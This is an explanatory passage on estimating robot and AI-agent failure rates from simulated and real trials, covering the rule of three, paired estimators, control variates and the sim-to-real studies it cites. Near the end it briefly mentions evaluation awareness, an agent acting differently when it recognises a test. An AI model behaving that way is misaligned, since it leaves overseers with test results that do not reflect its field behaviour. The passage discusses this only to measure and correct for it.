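If a robot fails each run with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which

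(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. No failures in 300 runs puts the rate below about 1%, and no failures in 3,000 puts it below 0.1%. The rule is slightly too cautious for small samples. For 10 runs it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which reports ten trials per task, gives 28% using another standard formula.

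When the runs are simulated, the rule limits only the simulated failure rate. SimuHome recorded no failures in 240 trials with single lights, which would put its failure rate below 1.25%, but the camera check in the real home failed in 17.5% of the same trials. More simulated trials would have lowered the limit without making it any more accurate about the real home. Similarly, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) increased the number of simulated starting positions to 200, which reduced the uncertainty about the simulated results but not about the real robot.

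The rule is more useful for checking simulated passes in the field. A developer can pick n passes at random and repeat each one on the real robot. If none fails, false clearances probably make up less than 3/n of all passes, so 60 successful repeats would put the share below 5%. Exposing a bad simulator takes far fewer trials. In the Donkey Car study, 25 of the 86 passes on corrupted images failed on the real car, so repeating ten at random would have had about a 97% chance of revealing at least one false clearance.

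### Correcting a simulated failure rate

Most robots fail sometimes, so developers usually need to estimate a rate rather than prove that it is near zero. The paired estimator combines many simulated runs with a few real ones:

1. Choose cases at random from those the robot will meet in the field.
2. Simulate all of them.
3. Choose some of them at random and run those on the real robot as well.
4. Calculate the average difference between the real and simulated results in these pairs, and add it to the overall simulated failure rate.

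With N simulated runs and n pairs, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

where s is 1 for a simulated failure and 0 for a simulated pass, and r is the same for the real run. The method is a form of prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed to combine a large number of machine-learning predictions with a few reliable labels. Astronomers, for example, can use it to correct a computer's classification of many galaxies with a smaller set that people have classified.

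In this invented example, a robot fails 8% of 1,000 simulated runs. The developer also has 50 pairs:

| | Real failure | Real pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated failure** | 4 | 1 |
| **Simulated pass** | 3 | 42 |

In 50 trials, the real robot failed 7 times and the simulated one 5 times. The difference is (7 − 5)/50 = 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 4% = 12%.

The difference is +1 in three pairs, −1 in one pair and 0 in the other 46. Its variance is 4/50 − 0.04² = 0.0784, which gives the correction a standard error of √(0.0784/50), or 4.0 points. Including the uncertainty from the 1,000 simulated runs raises the total standard error to only 4.05 points. The 50 real trials alone would give an estimate of 14% with a standard error of √(0.14 × 0.86/50), or 4.9 points. Matching the paired estimate's precision with real trials alone would take about 73 trials.

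The result is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 20%. A million more simulated runs would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. The next table shows how many field trials the developer would need for greater precision, assuming the same pattern of failures and unlimited simulation.

| 95% margin of error | Pairs needed | Real trials needed without simulation |
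|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 30 | 46 |
| ±5 points | 120 | 185 |
| ±3 points | 335 | 514 |
| ±1 point | 3,000 | 4,600 |

### When the simulator does not help

The gain depends on whether the simulator and the robot fail in the same cases. Suppose the 50 pairs in the example still include 7 real and 5 simulated failures, but the number of pairs in which both fail varies. The corrected estimate stays at 12%, but its standard error changes.

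| Shared failures | Correlation | Standard error, paired estimator | Standard error, control variates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 2.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 0.63 | 4.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 3 | 0.44 | 4.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5.7 points | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 0.06 | 6.4 points | 4.9 points |

With three shared failures, the paired estimator is no more precise than the 50 real trials alone, and with fewer it is less precise because the simulated results mostly add noise. A simulator can therefore predict the overall failure rate well without making this estimate more precise.

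The last column shows a remedy, the method of control variates. The developer multiplies each simulated result by a factor β, which is close to 1 when the simulator agrees well with the robot and close to 0 when it does not. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance of the estimate when β has its best value. With n pairs, k additional simulated runs, a correlation of ρ and a variance of σ² in the real results, it is

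(σ²/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)]

Even with unlimited simulation, the variance cannot fall below (1 − ρ²) times its value for real trials alone. Simulation can therefore save at most a quarter of the real trials when the correlation is 0.5, and about four fifths when it is 0.9.

In practice, the developer has to estimate β and the variance from the same few pairs, so the stated interval can be too narrow. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* tested this by treating one version of a simulator as reality. The intervals from control variates contained the true value less often as the number of simulated runs grew. The paper's method, SureSim, uses the paired estimator with wider intervals that remain valid for small samples.

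### How many real trials researchers have saved

The SureSim researchers tested two learned policies on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. Luo and colleagues at NVIDIA used control variates for a self-driving car and a four-legged robot.

| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, policy trained on one object | 60 | 0.70 | Over 25% of real trials |
| Arm, general policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials |
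| Arm, general policy, three easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Car, distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real samples |
| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |

A saving of 25% means that 60 pairs were as informative as about 80 real trials. For the first policy, each trial was an average over five starting positions for one object, so the 60 pairs took 300 runs of the real arm. The variances in the paper suggest that the saving could have been nearly half, but it was smaller, partly because intervals guaranteed to hold for small samples have to be wider.

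The third test failed because there were few failures to predict. From the three easier positions, the real arm averaged 98% of the maximum score, and the differences between real and simulated scores varied twice as much as the real scores did. The same problem could affect many robots close to release.

The car's sixfold gain comes from an unusually favourable case. The simulator rebuilt scenes from recorded drives and ran the same driving policy in them, which probably explains the nearly perfect correlation. Luo and colleagues also measured average distances, not failures. A simulator can accurately predict the robot car's distance to the nearest car and still fail to predict the few collisions.

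For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues raised the low correlation to 0.62 by training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. They say that reducing the variance as much without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the 50 pairs they used to train the model. The variance fell by only 6%, which about 12 more real tests would also have achieved.

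Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also use a small number of paired runs to correct simulated results for robot arms. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, argue that neither prediction-powered inference nor control variates can take full advantage of simulation, because real data remain scarce. They instead use simulators to predict whether the next real result will be above or below the current average, and give more weight to results predicted with more confidence. Unequal weights can bias the average, so the method is more accurate than a plain average only if it reduces variance by more than the square of that bias.

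If developers check an ordinary 95% interval after every trial and stop when it looks good, the interval is unreliable, because they are more likely to stop after a series of lucky results. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines the betting method with intervals that stay valid no matter when testing stops.

### Cases missing from the pairs

All these calculations assume that the paired cases are a random sample of what the robot will meet in the field. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect data on interesting or dangerous situations instead. Equipment can also limit which cases can be tested, as in the pedestrian tests at GoMentum Station. A correction based on such pairs may be wrong for cases that were not tested.

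The simulated cases also have to be representative. The SureSim study used about 120 real objects and added more than 2,100 virtual ones from an online collection. For the general policy with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.82 on copies of the real objects but 0.77 on the additional ones. Applying the paired estimator to the published averages gives about 0.78, compared with 0.825 in the real trials. The lower estimate is better only if the online collection is closer than the real objects to what the robot will handle in use.

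Testers can miss large differences between policies if a condition such as lighting stays the same in all the pairs. In simulation, Xu and colleagues tested two policies that operated a small part of an object, with success rates of 85% and 79%. When they changed the lighting severely, one policy succeeded 83% of the time and the other only 11%. Testers who collected pairs only under normal laboratory lighting would not be able to tell which policy was safe to use elsewhere.

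Rare cases are the hardest to include. Suppose 1% of a delivery robot's jobs involve a glass door, and the robot always fails at them. A random sample of 50 jobs has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing none. If the simulator has no glass doors either, the estimated failure rate will be about 1 percentage point too low, and the standard error will not reflect this bias. Even thousands of pairs will not correct it if the developer pairs only cases that the simulator can represent.

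Oversampling difficult cases can help if the developer corrects for it, as with the estimates of rare harmful replies. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways of choosing camera angles, table heights and object positions with a limit of 100 real trials. Luo and colleagues still recommend separate tests for known failure modes because their method estimates only an average.

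### Using the method for LLM agents

No published study appears to have used paired trials to correct an LLM agent's failure rate in a sandbox. Luo and colleagues mention work that applies prediction-powered inference to evaluating language models, but its purpose is to reduce the cost of human labelling. People check a sample of the answers a program has graded. This corrects grading errors but not errors caused by an unrealistic simulated tool or user.

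Correcting a sandbox's results would require running the same agent on the same tasks with both simulated and real tools or users, and such data are rare. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that few studies have directly compared how simulated and human users behave in conversation. The τ-bench studies that replaced simulated customers with people come close to providing such data, since a developer could pair the results by task.

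Paired trials would also correct for evaluation awareness, because they measure the difference between test and field results, whatever its cause. But the field half of each pair would have to come from ordinary use, not from another test that the agent might recognise.

The method could not have reduced the number of real trials needed in the smart-home study. SimuHome never reported a failure, so the correction would equal the real failure rate. A simulator that gives the same result every time provides no information about which real trials will fail.

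Chatbots misbehave so rarely that the method would need far more field data than the robot studies used. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 10 per 100,000 would take about 30,000 real replies without a failure. A large chatbot company could collect that many in a limited release, but any failures would affect real users.
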